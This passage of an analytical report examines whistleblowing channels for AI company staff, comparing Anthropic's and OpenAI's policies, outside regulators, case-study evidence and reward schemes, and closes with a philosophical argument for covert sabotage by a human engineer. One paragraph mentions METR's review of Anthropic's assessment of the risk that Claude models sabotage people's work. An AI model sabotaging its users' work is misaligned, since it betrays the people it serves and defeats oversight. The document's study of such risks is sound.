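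The revision apparently did less to address complaints against senior people. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine companies by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, scored the March version. It gave Anthropic 0 out of 10 for providing a separate channel for reports about senior executives or board members, and 5 for having an impartial recipient. Anthropic also got 0 each for acknowledging reports within seven days, giving feedback within three months, and letting the person who made the report appeal.

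What an employee can report also depends on what the RSP currently requires. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic for weakening its commitment to pause development when it rewrote the RSP as version 3.0. An employee who thinks the company should have paused under the old wording may now have no breach to report. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, so she should cite the version that applied when the suspected breach occurred.

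### OpenAI's two procedures

The Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) issued on January 12 is broader. It applies to everyone who works for the company, including contractors, and has separate procedures for misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns".

At OpenAI, misconduct mainly means breaking a law or a company policy. An engineer can report it to her manager, HR, the legal team, the Compliance team or security investigators. She can also use the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports and lets staff reply without learning who sent them. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews people. The investigator then agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The engineer should get an update within 30 days, unless circumstances are unusual. If the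 case involved retaliation or harassment, the company may contact her again 30 to 45 days after closing it.

At OpenAI, a safety concern is a good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The company prefers staff to raise concerns in ordinary meetings, but staff can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then asks experts whether the right people are making the decision and whether they have enough information. If so, Compliance may close the matter. Otherwise it can take the concern to senior leaders, to an internal Safety Advisory Group, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. It sets no deadline and promises only to tell the engineer when the review is over.

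The same event can fall under either procedure. OpenAI gives "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", its counterpart to the RSP, as an example of a safety concern, but it treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. If an engineer reports only that a team skipped a required test, Compliance may just check that the right managers knew. If she attaches a message in which the team agreed to skip a test they knew was required, the company has grounds to investigate. She should include any evidence of intent in her first report.

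OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the gentler procedure. Many researchers would stop speaking up if every disagreement about risk led to interviews and a case file. The people who launched Challenger could also have learned from a review like this that engineers still objected. But such a review would not help much if the decision-makers had heard the objection and overruled it for bad reasons.

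OpenAI forbids retaliation for making a report, helping someone else make one, or "refusing to participate in misconduct". It recognises subtle forms of retaliation, such as a pattern of isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An engineer who gets her first poor review a month after making a report would have to argue over whether it was retaliation or honest feedback, so she should keep copies of her earlier reviews, if company rules allow it.

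### The legal team's part in OpenAI's process

The first published version of OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, a three-page document, listed the legal team as one of four places to report them (OpenAI, 2024). Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI for running its channels through that team, because the same lawyers would have to respond on the company's behalf if a complaint became a dispute. Even if they found the complaint justified, they would have no general duty to report it to the government.

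AIWI raised the same objection with OpenAI's leadership, who said they were already rewriting the policy. The 2026 version makes Compliance responsible for tracking each concern and coordinating the response. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls this a partial answer, and judges that OpenAI at least partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations.

OpenAI's legal team can still receive misconduct reports, and the company does not explain how independent Compliance is of the lawyers, HR and the executives. AIWI also points out that OpenAI has not promised to give up attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's communications with its lawyers confidential. If lawyers take part in discussions about a report, OpenAI might be able to withhold records of those discussions from an employee who later sues for retaliation. The criticism was stronger in 2024 than it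 is now, but OpenAI could answer what remains by publishing who the head of Compliance reports to and who can dismiss that person.

AIWI found other gaps. OpenAI offers no appeal, and the policy does not promise the monthly updates that SB 53 requires.

### Which companies have published a policy

AIWI rates companies on how much they disclose about their whistleblowing systems, not on how well those systems work. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than the existence of a policy. At Level 1 it publishes the policy, and at Level 2 it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and any complaints of retaliation. The undated table in AIWI's *AI Companies* covers six developers and places only OpenAI at Level 1. It still marks Anthropic "No", although AIWI reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had become the second of the six to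 publish its policy. None has reached Level 2. Publishing such evidence is fairly common in other industries. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

The Future of Life Institute made a wider comparison, using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. It scored each company on 29 aspects of its policy, such as confidentiality and deadlines:

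| Company | What the public could read | Policy score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The RSP reporting policy, but not its general whistleblowing policy | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, which lists ways to report | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | The whole Raising Concerns Policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | A harassment policy, and a summary of its whistleblower policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | A statement that staff can report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies | 1.0 |
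| Alibaba Cloud | A code of ethics that refers to reporting rules | 0.5 |
| Mistral | A statement that it has a policy and an anonymous channel | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | Nothing found | 0 |
| Z.ai | Nothing found | 0 |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a dedicated policy by that date. Meta told the institute that it was also developing a way for staff to report catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework. Staff at the other seven companies may want to check whether their employer has published a policy since June.

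The small differences among the top three mean little. The institute gave 0 wherever it had no information, so a low score may reflect secrecy rather than a missing protection. Google scored almost as well as Anthropic without publishing a full policy, because the institute also counted companies' survey answers. OpenAI's 0 for two-way anonymous reporting looks mistaken, since its policy says the Integrity Line allows this. OpenAI also got full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about executives, but AIWI found no such process in the same policy.

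All nine companies scored 0 for measuring whether their reporting systems work, for having an outside body certify them, and for monitoring retaliation for a year after a case closes. OpenAI follows up after 30 to 45 days, which would miss a manager who waits until the next annual review to retaliate.

Three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, answered the survey's detailed questions about whistleblowing. All three said that the staff who handle reports can investigate senior managers and bring in outside experts without anyone's approval. The published results include two companies' answers about what their policies specify on retaliation. Both said they set penalties for people who retaliate, but neither claimed to have a documented procedure for investigating retaliation or specific remedies, such as reinstatement, for the person who suffers it. These are the companies' own descriptions,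 and employees may find that the system works differently.

A company with a reasonable policy can still treat critics harshly. Meta scored 4.7, but it enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

### How often staff use these channels

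No major AI company regularly publishes how many whistleblowing reports it receives, but Anthropic has given some information to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the assessment or the documents it relied on. Anthropic answered METR's follow-up questions partly in writing and partly in calls. AIWI describes this as an informal disclosure of how staff had used the reporting channel, and would like Anthropic to make such disclosures regularly.

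METR's question is a good one for any outside reviewer, because a complaint from staff would show the reviewer where to look. But the question covered only one risk report and its supporting documents, so even a complete answer would not show how many people had used the channel to report other problems.

A low number of reports would also be ambiguous, since staff may have nothing to report or may be afraid to speak up. *AI Companies* cites a 2020 study by George Washington University of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. Firms with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Good managers might both encourage reports and avoid fines, so the study does not prove that the reports prevented fines or lawsuits. It does suggest that a company with no reports should look into why before taking that as a good sign.

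Some evidence suggests that AI staff don't trust internal reporting channels. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors at frontier developers and concluded that a large share did not know about or understand their company's system. One respondent to an anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels and thought dismissal less likely. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the company's whistleblowing training. AIWI doesn't say how many people it spoke to, and those with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk, so this evidence doesn't show how common such fears are.

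AIWI has since begun a more systematic survey with Coventry University. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers their concerns, what stops them from speaking up, and which channels they would use. Because respondents are anonymous, the questionnaire includes small factual questions that only employees of these companies should be able to answer. AIWI promises to publish a report, but the survey's page showed no results in June 2026. On the same page, AIWI promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. A nervous employee would want AIWI to resolve this contradiction before taking part.

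### Whether it is safer to start inside or outside

AIWI cites the SEC's 2021 report to Congress, which found that about three-quarters of the people who won awards for their tips had first raised the matter within their organisation. It also reports that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involved people who first reported internally. The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially where the company's legal department handles the reports.

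The 95 per cent figure leaves out everyone who reported a concern and suffered no retaliation, so it does not show that reporting internally is more dangerous. If 950 out of 1,000 whistleblowers first reported internally and 50 first reported externally, and employers punished one in ten of each group, there would be 95 cases of retaliation in the first group and 5 in the second. Internal reporters would account for 95 per cent of the cases even though both routes were equally risky.

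If only 750 of the 1,000 start inside, in line with the figure for award winners, and there are still 95 cases among them and 5 among the rest, the risk would be about 13 per cent for those who start inside and 2 per cent for those who start outside. The internal route would then be roughly six times as dangerous. But the three-quarters figure describes people whose tips led to a successful case, and they may differ from whistleblowers in general. Neither figure includes an employee whose manager thanked her and fixed the problem, because she had no reason to contact the SEC. To compare the two routes properly, researchers would need to follow everyone who reported, including the people for whom it went well.

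Internal reports may still carry more risk than reports to a regulator, because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, and a regulator may keep the person's name confidential. The law can also add to the risk. In the Digital Realty case, the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, doesn't protect employees from retaliation if they report a securities problem only to their company and not to the SEC.

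The choice should therefore depend on the concern. If a safeguard has failed and nobody senior seems to be hiding it, an internal report is the fastest way to get it fixed, and it would be odd to write to a regulator first. If the engineer thinks executives already know, or would lose a lot of money by admitting the problem, she should talk to an independent lawyer before she tells anyone at the company. AIWI gives the same advice for any high-stakes concern.

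### Choices for the people who design a channel

A company that is writing its own policy has to make at least five choices, each of which can prevent a particular failure:

| Choice | Failure it should prevent | A rule that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The person responsible for the problem judges the complaint | Send a copy to someone outside management, such as a board member |
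| Anonymity | A witness keeps quiet, or sends one vague message that nobody can follow up | Use an outside hotline that carries messages both ways |
| Deadlines | A report sits unread until the company has released the model | Set the deadline by the date of the harm, with a short maximum |
| Appeal to the board | One mistaken or biased reviewer has the last word | Let the reporter ask a board committee to look again |
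| Contractors | The only witness works for another firm and has no channel | Give contractors the same access and protection as employees |

Who receives a report probably matters most, because a biased recipient can meet every deadline and still dismiss a concern that deserved attention. A board committee is a better check, though its members may know little about AI and meet only every few weeks. The company could address this by giving the committee its own technical adviser.

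Anonymous reporting protects engineers less in a small team. If only three engineers saw a test result, a report about it almost identifies its author, even if the hotline withholds the name. The company could make the author harder to identify by having investigators request records from several teams at once.

OpenAI's policy also covers contractors, but they are supposed to go to their own employer first unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. This makes sense for a payroll complaint, but a tester who has found a dangerous flaw in a model should go straight to OpenAI, because the employer may not want to upset a large customer.

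### When the company has accepted a government order

Neither policy would have helped the on-call engineer much between six and seven on Friday. If she worked at OpenAI and reported the order through the Integrity Line at five past six, the company could acknowledge her report on Tuesday and still meet its target. Anthropic has an emergency alerting system, but it is for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of the company's services.

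Her objection also doesn't fit the categories well. Cutting off customers does not breach Anthropic's RSP, which is about controlling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI defines a safety concern more broadly, and she could argue that suddenly withdrawing a model puts hospital patients at risk. But if the chief executive had accepted the order on legal advice, Compliance could reasonably conclude that the right people had made a policy decision and close the matter. OpenAI tells staff that if a decision was well-intentioned, soundly reasoned and properly debated, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

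An engineer would have a better case for reporting a concern if the government wanted safeguards removed. If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required those safeguards, an engineer there could report the removal as a breach, unless the company had changed the policy first. An OpenAI engineer could report the removal as a safety concern, and as misconduct if managers were knowingly violating the company's own policy.

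OpenAI's ban on punishing people who refuse to take part in misconduct might also help an engineer who declined the order. The company defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred, but the wording leaves unclear whether that standard applies to refusals. If it does, the policy would protect some honest mistakes that section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code does not, though the engineer might not be able to enforce the policy in court.

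Either company's channel could still correct a mistake in how managers carried out the order. The executive who accepted the order may not know that hospitals depend on the model, or that the engineers have cut off far more customers than the government asked. A report on Friday night could lead someone to restore the hospitals' access on Monday. But Compliance cannot investigate the department that sent the letter, so if the engineer thinks the government itself has broken the law, she will need to find someone outside the company who can.

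## Reporting to a regulator or an independent body

Several outside bodies accept reports from AI staff, but their powers differ widely. The EU's AI Office can investigate the company that trained a model. California's attorney general can sue it. The SEC can punish it for misleading investors, and a member of Congress can question it in public. An engineer should therefore decide what she wants to happen before choosing a recipient. If she wants a missing safeguard restored, a regulator with power over the company will probably help more than a sympathetic member of Congress.

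### Advice before any disclosure

An engineer can start with groups that have no power over the company. In *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), AIWI offers to connect insiders, anonymously if they prefer, with pro bono lawyers interested in AI. Psst, another nonprofit, lets technology workers leave information in an encrypted online safe so its lawyers can look for other people with the same concern. The Signals Network, also a nonprofit, gives whistleblowers legal, psychological and security help.

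An engineer should speak to a lawyer before she gives any of these groups the details, because the law usually keeps conversations with her own lawyer confidential but may not protect those with a charity. She can still ask a charity questions that don't reveal secrets, such as which agency deals with false statements about a safety test.

### The European tool

The European Commission launched its AI Act Whistleblower Tool on November 24, 2025. AIWI calls it the first channel in the world built for AI staff, though AIWI advised the Commission on the drafting and has some stake in its success. Employees, contractors, suppliers and shareholders can use it if they have a professional connection to a company that the AI Office supervises. A hospital that lost access to a model would have to use the Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which is not anonymous.

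According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, an engineer can write to the AI Office in any official EU language and attach documents. She then gets a secure inbox through which officials can ask her questions without learning who she is. Three members of staff receive all the reports, and they need her consent before they share anything that identifies her. Pingen (2026) reports in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells her within fourteen whether it can handle the case. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it should tell her what it has done. If the matter falls outside its powers, it refers her to a national authority.

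Since August 2, 2026, the office has had formal powers to investigate providers of general-purpose models and enforce their duties, but it might not use them straight away. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) quotes the office's preference for starting with "technical compliance dialogues", which are discussions with the company about whether it is following the rules. These discussions could fix an honest mistake quickly, but the officials' questions could also reveal who reported the problem, so an engineer should tell the office how many other people have the same information.

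The on-call engineer could use the tool from California, but EU law would not protect her job, so she would depend on the office keeping her name secret. The Commission also invites information about activities that endanger health or public trust, which sounds broader than the AI Act. But the office can enforce only the Act, so it might be unable to act on a report of dangerous but lawful activity.

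It is too early to judge how well any of this works. Neither the Commission's pages on the tool nor its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, gives figures for reports received, investigations opened or problems corrected.

### California, the SEC and Congress

In California, employees covered by SB 53 can report a catastrophic risk through the state attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7* requires the attorney general to refer each call to the appropriate government authority and keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. This works well enough for reports of crime, but if a model is dangerous and nobody has broken a law, the appropriate authority is unclear, and LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene.

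The state's Office of Emergency Services also takes reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. Under SB 53 (LegiScan, *Bill Text*), it must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, so an engineer who reports as a member of the public has no guarantee that anyone will read her report. According to LawAI, the office also lacks clear powers to make a company change anything.

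California has published no figures yet. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services must each produce an annual report with anonymised totals, so outsiders should learn at least how many employee reports the attorney general has reviewed.

The SEC is the obvious place to report a company that has told investors something false about its safety. It is also the only one of these bodies with a long published record of paying for tips. Congress has no comparable system. A member who receives a report can write to the company, pass the report to a committee or ignore it, and Congress publishes no count of the AI reports its members receive.

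An engineer can send a complaint to more than one recipient. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recounts how Senator Grassley's office obtained a letter that whistleblowers had sent to the SEC's chairman in 2024 about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements. A senator's interest can make it harder for an agency to delay acting on a complaint, but it also means that more people have read the complaint.

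### What thirty earlier cases show

There have been too few AI whistleblowers to compare these routes by their results. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026), by Ethan Beri of Oxford University and Mauricio Baker of RAND, a research institute, covers other industries instead. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, and nearly three-quarters are American.

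The researchers spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, using interviews, press reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the report. They used Wikipedia only for the names. Where they could not find an answer, they gave a range. For example, at least 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation and three cases were unclear, so the share in the sample is between 57 and 67 per cent.

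Motives were harder to code because whistleblowers have an incentive to claim noble ones. Beri and Baker compared the whistleblower's account with other people's, and with the position of colleagues who knew and kept quiet. They left a field blank when they were not confident.

| Feature of the case | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| Grudge among the motives | At least 33% |
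| Money among the motives | 27% |
| Retaliation | 57–67% |
| Damage to career | 43–57% |
| Whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Whistleblower had taken part in the wrongdoing | 20–33% |

The typical whistleblower was in their mid-forties, well educated, and a mid-level employee or executive at a large organisation. Most reported within a year of discovering the problem, and most did so while still employed there. Many had mixed motives. Harassment was the most common retaliation, followed by dismissal. Four people received death threats. Four whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of them, both leakers of American government secrets, later lost it.

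The sample is biased, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. Lists of notable whistleblowers include people who became famous and usually succeeded, but leave out engineers whose reports nobody read or who decided not to report.

Whistleblowers who stay anonymous rarely become famous, so the 13 per cent figure for anonymity is almost no guide to how many want to hide their names. Beri and Baker also suspect that many whistleblowers were too distressed to think clearly about protecting themselves. They cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems.

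The retaliation figure is only a rough guide. Dismissals make better news stories than quiet corrections, so famous cases may involve retaliation more often than ordinary ones. The sample is also small. Even if Beri and Baker had drawn their 30 cases at random from all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 39 to 73 per cent. Retaliation is clearly common enough that a reporting system has to plan for it, but these cases don't show that an engineer's chance of suffering it is six in ten.

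There is better evidence that whistleblowers report inside their organisation first and then go outside it. The sampling explains some of this pattern, since people whose managers fix the problem rarely become famous. But Beri and Baker note that a 2019 study of British whistleblowers by Wim Vandekerckhove and Arron Phillips, which did not select famous cases, found the same pattern. This suggests that outside bodies often hear from people whose employers have failed to resolve their concerns, and who may already be in trouble at work.

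The study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers also supports the finding about moral motives. Its subjects named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons, although the law entitled them to 15 to 25 per cent of any money the government recovered. Both studies rely partly on what people said about themselves, but self-flattery is unlikely to explain all 26 cases in which Beri and Baker found a moral motive.

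### Proposals for an AI whistleblower office

Beri and Baker want a central office for the whole AI industry that would receive reports, investigate them and reward the people who made them. Staff could report anonymously, either through a lawyer or on a secure website. The law would forbid retaliation, and people who faced threats of violence could get witness protection. The office would publicise itself, partly through compulsory training at AI companies, because the SEC's whistleblower programme started slowly, possibly because too few people knew about it.

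They also propose that the office advise people who are not sure what they have seen. In at least 40 per cent of their cases the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act, and an AI engineer may also not know whether a worrying test result breaks a rule. An adviser could tell her whether her belief is reasonable before she risks anything. The advisers should probably work separately from the investigators. Otherwise, a hypothetical question might start an investigation.

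They know of only one other paper on whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical. They say they concentrated on attracting reports rather than processing them, and their evidence is better suited to explaining what leads people to report than to deciding what the office should do next.

Congress could create a special inspector general for AI to hear from whistleblowers, whose office would mainly look for violations of AI rules. In April 2025, commenting on a draft of California's report on frontier AI policy, LawAI suggested a government hotline or office for AI disclosures. It also wanted the law to protect people who report serious risks even when no law or company policy has been broken. That proposal would better suit an engineer who thought a lawful release was far too dangerous.

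It is less clear what a hotline would do with a report like hers. If the company has broken no law, it can't be fined, and an official who agrees with her may be able to do nothing except write a letter expressing concern. AIWI argues in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) that an agency with the power to act matters as much as protection for the whistleblower. A hotline for lawful risks would need at least the power to demand the company's documents and a written answer within a few days. If the answer was poor, officials could warn other agencies or tell legislators that the law has a gap. The company might reasonably object that officials were second-guessing lawful decisions, so they should use these powers only for a serious danger, not an ordinary disagreement about risk.

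### Whether a reward would be large enough

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects, and Beri and Baker think AI staff should get at least that share. Whether such a reward would persuade an engineer to report depends almost entirely on the size of the fine.

Suppose an engineer earns the median Anthropic pay of about $557,000, roughly half of it in shares. Three years of unvested shares would be worth around $850,000. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Under a law that set fines at 1 per cent of revenue, a company with $5 billion in revenue would pay $50 million.

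| | $1 million fine | $50 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| Award at 10% | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Award at 30% | $300,000 | $15 million |
| Compared with $850,000 in unvested shares | 12% to 35% | About 6 to 18 times as much |

The smaller award would not replace her shares even if she were certain to get it. It falls even further short of the nearly $2 million that AIWI says Daniel Kokotajlo risked. Under the SEC's own rule she would get nothing, because the SEC pays awards only when penalties exceed $1 million.

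A higher percentage wouldn't solve this. Beri and Baker explain that an award must stay below the fine, or a company and an employee could arrange a violation, collect the reward and split the profit. Even 90 per cent of a $1 million fine would barely cover her shares. Beri and Baker therefore also recommend fines large enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law.

With the larger fine, she could rationally take a considerable risk. If reporting were certain to cost her the $850,000, she would break even with a 17 per cent chance of a $5 million award, or about a 6 per cent chance of a $15 million one. She might keep her job or find another, so lower odds would be enough. But she would also have to wait, possibly for years, and the government might never collect the money. In fiscal year 2025, one whistleblower who had greatly helped an SEC investigation received no payment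 because the SEC had collected nothing by the time it made its final order.

No government currently offers AI staff who report their employer a share of a large fine. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, but the AI Office pays no rewards. SB 53 provides for neither large fines nor rewards.

### Whether money attracts the wrong reports

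A reward might tempt people to send in weak or invented reports. Beri and Baker reply that a false report does little harm unless it succeeds. If an office often fined companies on bad evidence, a company might conclude that it would be punished whether or not it obeyed the rules, and stop obeying them. An office that rejects bad reports avoids this. That is a good answer about deterrence, but somebody still has to read the bad reports, which may delay the response to a serious one.

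Money might also deter people who would have reported out of conscience, either because payment makes a moral act feel like a sale or because colleagues will assume they did it for the money. A 2023 literature review by Niklas Wallmeier, which Beri and Baker cite, finds that rewards make people in experiments more likely to report wrongdoing, but that the evidence on whether rewards displace moral motives is conflicting. The subjects of the pharmaceutical study kept their moral reasons while a reward was on offer, but the study can't show whether rewards deter others, because anyone deterred would not have been in it.

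The 30 cases also do not show that money is unimportant, because only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. Money could have been the only motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, an outsider who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

Larger programmes offer some indirect evidence. Princeton CITP reports that whistleblowers' tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, about 70 per cent of the money the US government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023. Whistleblowers in many of those cases could claim a share. The figure shows that insiders' information is valuable, but not how much of it the rewards prompted, since some whistleblowers would surely have come forward anyway.

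On balance, the case for rewards is fairly strong where a company has broken a rule and faces a substantial fine, but rewards do nothing for an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law. Beri and Baker also warn that introducing a very generous scheme all at once could make AI companies resist other measures, such as outside audits. They suggest extending it gradually.

### Telling a serious report from a mistaken one

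An office that attracted many reports would have to sort them. In an invented example, it receives 1,000 reports in a year, 20 of which describe a real and serious danger. A first reader passes on nine in ten of the serious reports and wrongly passes on one in ten of the rest. The investigators then receive 116 reports, only 18 of them serious, and two serious reports have been rejected. Any office looking for rare dangers will have this problem, even with good readers.

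The investigators therefore need enough technical knowledge to separate the 18 from the 98. A lawyer can see whether a company missed a filing deadline, but only someone who has worked with large models can tell whether a test result is alarming or comes from a badly written test. LawAI says that California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services both need access to this expertise. The investigators also have to be able to ask questions, so an anonymous report is much more useful if it comes with an inbox, as in the European tool. One reply, such as the date of the test or the name of the log file, may be enough to confirm or dismiss a report.

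Security matters more here than in most fields, because a file of reports from several AI companies would be a list of unfixed weaknesses. Staff at the receiving body should ask for the least sensitive evidence that is sufficient, and inspect anything highly dangerous on the company's premises.

Deadlines should be shorter when the danger is more immediate. The European tool allows fourteen working days for deciding whether a case is within its powers. That would be reasonable for a false statement in a safety report, but too long for a model due for release on Monday. SB 53 gives a developer 24 hours to tell the authorities about an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury, but it sets no deadline for the attorney general to read an employee's report about the same incident. An office could have a duty officer look at every report within a day and pick out the urgent ones.

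The SEC has more experience sorting tips than any other body in this section. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips, of which two people sent roughly 12,000. The same two had sent over 14,000 the year before. Excluding their tips, the total rose from just under 11,000 in fiscal 2024 to about 15,000 in fiscal 2025. An AI office could also expect some people to send large numbers of reports. It would need to set aside repetitive reports without blocking the senders, because a later report from them might be valid.

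In the same year the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and issued final orders denying awards to 275. It permanently barred five people from the programme over frivolous claims. It reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report, and four because the whistleblower had joined in the misconduct or profited from it. Someone who reports internally first may get a larger award, which gives people some reason to go to their employer before the SEC.

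These figures do not give a success rate, because most tips never become award claims and an award made in 2025 usually rewards a tip from several years earlier. The SEC's annual report also does not show how many tips led to an investigation or how long each one waited, which an engineer would most like to know. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 estimate that 30 to 50 employees were sifting tens of thousands of tips a year. At 27,000 tips a year, each employee would have between 540 and 900.

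The total paid out fell sharply from 2024, when the SEC awarded over $255 million to 47 people. Two of them shared about $98 million, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen, so much of the drop may only reflect the absence of very large cases. Advocates quoted by Whistleblower Network News fear that people will stop coming forward if the SEC keeps denying awards, though the number of tips does not show this yet. Outten & Golden, which also represents whistleblowers, says that the enforcement staff is lean and that a reorganisation closed some units. An AI office with a generous reward and too few investigators could easily end up in the same position.

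### When the government gave the order

Most of these arrangements assume that the company is at fault and the government will judge it fairly. They suit an engineer who finds her company secretly evading a lawful order. If Anthropic had kept foreign customers connected in June, the Commerce Department would have been the natural place to report it. But the on-call engineer may be complaining that the Commerce Department itself exceeded its powers, and a federal whistleblower office under the same President might be slow to investigate.

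In 43 per cent of Beri and Baker's cases, the organisation at fault was part of a government, and intelligence was the most common industry.

People inside the executive branch usually report to an inspector general, especially when classified material is involved. An inspector general can obtain a department's documents, interview its officials and report to both the department's head and Congress. But an inspector general cannot cancel an order, and the President can dismiss inspectors general. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025.

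Judges are much harder to remove, and they can suspend an order or strike it down, but they don't act on tips. Someone the order has injured must sue, as Legion LegalTech did in June, and a quick ruling is unlikely. The engineer can help mainly as a witness to the order's effects.

Legislators can move faster, as the four House members who questioned the June controls did, and they do not work for the President. But a single member can only request answers, and a committee usually needs the majority party's support to compel them. Members can also have political reasons to bury or exaggerate a report, which is harder to do if the engineer tells one member of each party. Her legal protection is uncertain, because SB 53 covers reports to a "federal authority" and LawAI warns that the phrase might not include members of Congress.

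State officials are independent of the federal government, but California's SB 53 lets the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services pass employees' reports to it. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, a list that omits the risk to the employee. An engineer reporting a federal order to California should report anonymously, or have her lawyer ask who else will see her name.

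A foreign regulator is the most independent recipient but also the most dangerous. The EU's AI Office could act if an American order led a company to strip safeguards from a model that it also sells in Europe, but it has no power over the order itself. The AI Act also does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes. The American immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, but not to foreign ones. An engineer whose report included classified or export-controlled information could face prosecution at home. She should get a lawyer's advice before sending a foreign government anything about a national security order.

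Congress could reduce the problem by placing an AI whistleblower office under its own authority, like the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office's head could serve a fixed term, and the law could require the office to send any report about an executive order to the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees. The office could not fine companies, because enforcing the law belongs to the executive, so it would have to refer ordinary violations to an agency or a prosecutor. To handle a complaint about the government's own order, it would mainly need the power to get documents and the freedom to publish its findings.

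## Whether secret sabotage can be justified

If the government itself gave the order, an engineer may find that nobody she can report to can stop it in time. She might then consider pretending to carry it out while secretly making sure it fails.

Philosophers who defend breaking the law on moral grounds have mostly had open protest in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* sets out the usual account, in which civil disobedience is a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law by people willing to accept the legal consequences. A saboteur acts in secret and usually hopes to avoid those consequences, so she needs a different defence.

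### The case for sabotage

Candice Delmas (2018), in *A Duty to Resist*, argues that people sometimes have a duty to engage in "uncivil disobedience", her term for principled lawbreaking that is covert, evasive, anonymous, violent or deliberately offensive. She starts from the reasons philosophers give for obeying the law, one of which is the Samaritan duty to help people in serious danger. If citizens should obey the law partly because it protects others from danger, that reason doesn't apply to an order that puts others in grave danger, and the same duty may require someone to obstruct it.

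Some resistance works only if it is secret. A review of *A Duty to Resist* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of people who helped runaway slaves reach the free states or Canada. If they had announced what they were doing, as civil disobedience requires, slave-catchers would have found the fugitives.

Suppose officials order an AI company to hand over a model that they will use to find and arrest their political opponents. If an engineer openly refuses to transfer it, her manager will replace her within the hour. The board supports the officials, and the President has dismissed the inspector general who might have investigated. She can secretly make the transfer fail without hurting anyone, and a delay of a few days would probably let a court hear the case. An open refusal would keep her from taking part, but it wouldn't stop the arrests. If these facts are all true, it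 is hard to explain why she should refuse openly rather than sabotage the transfer.

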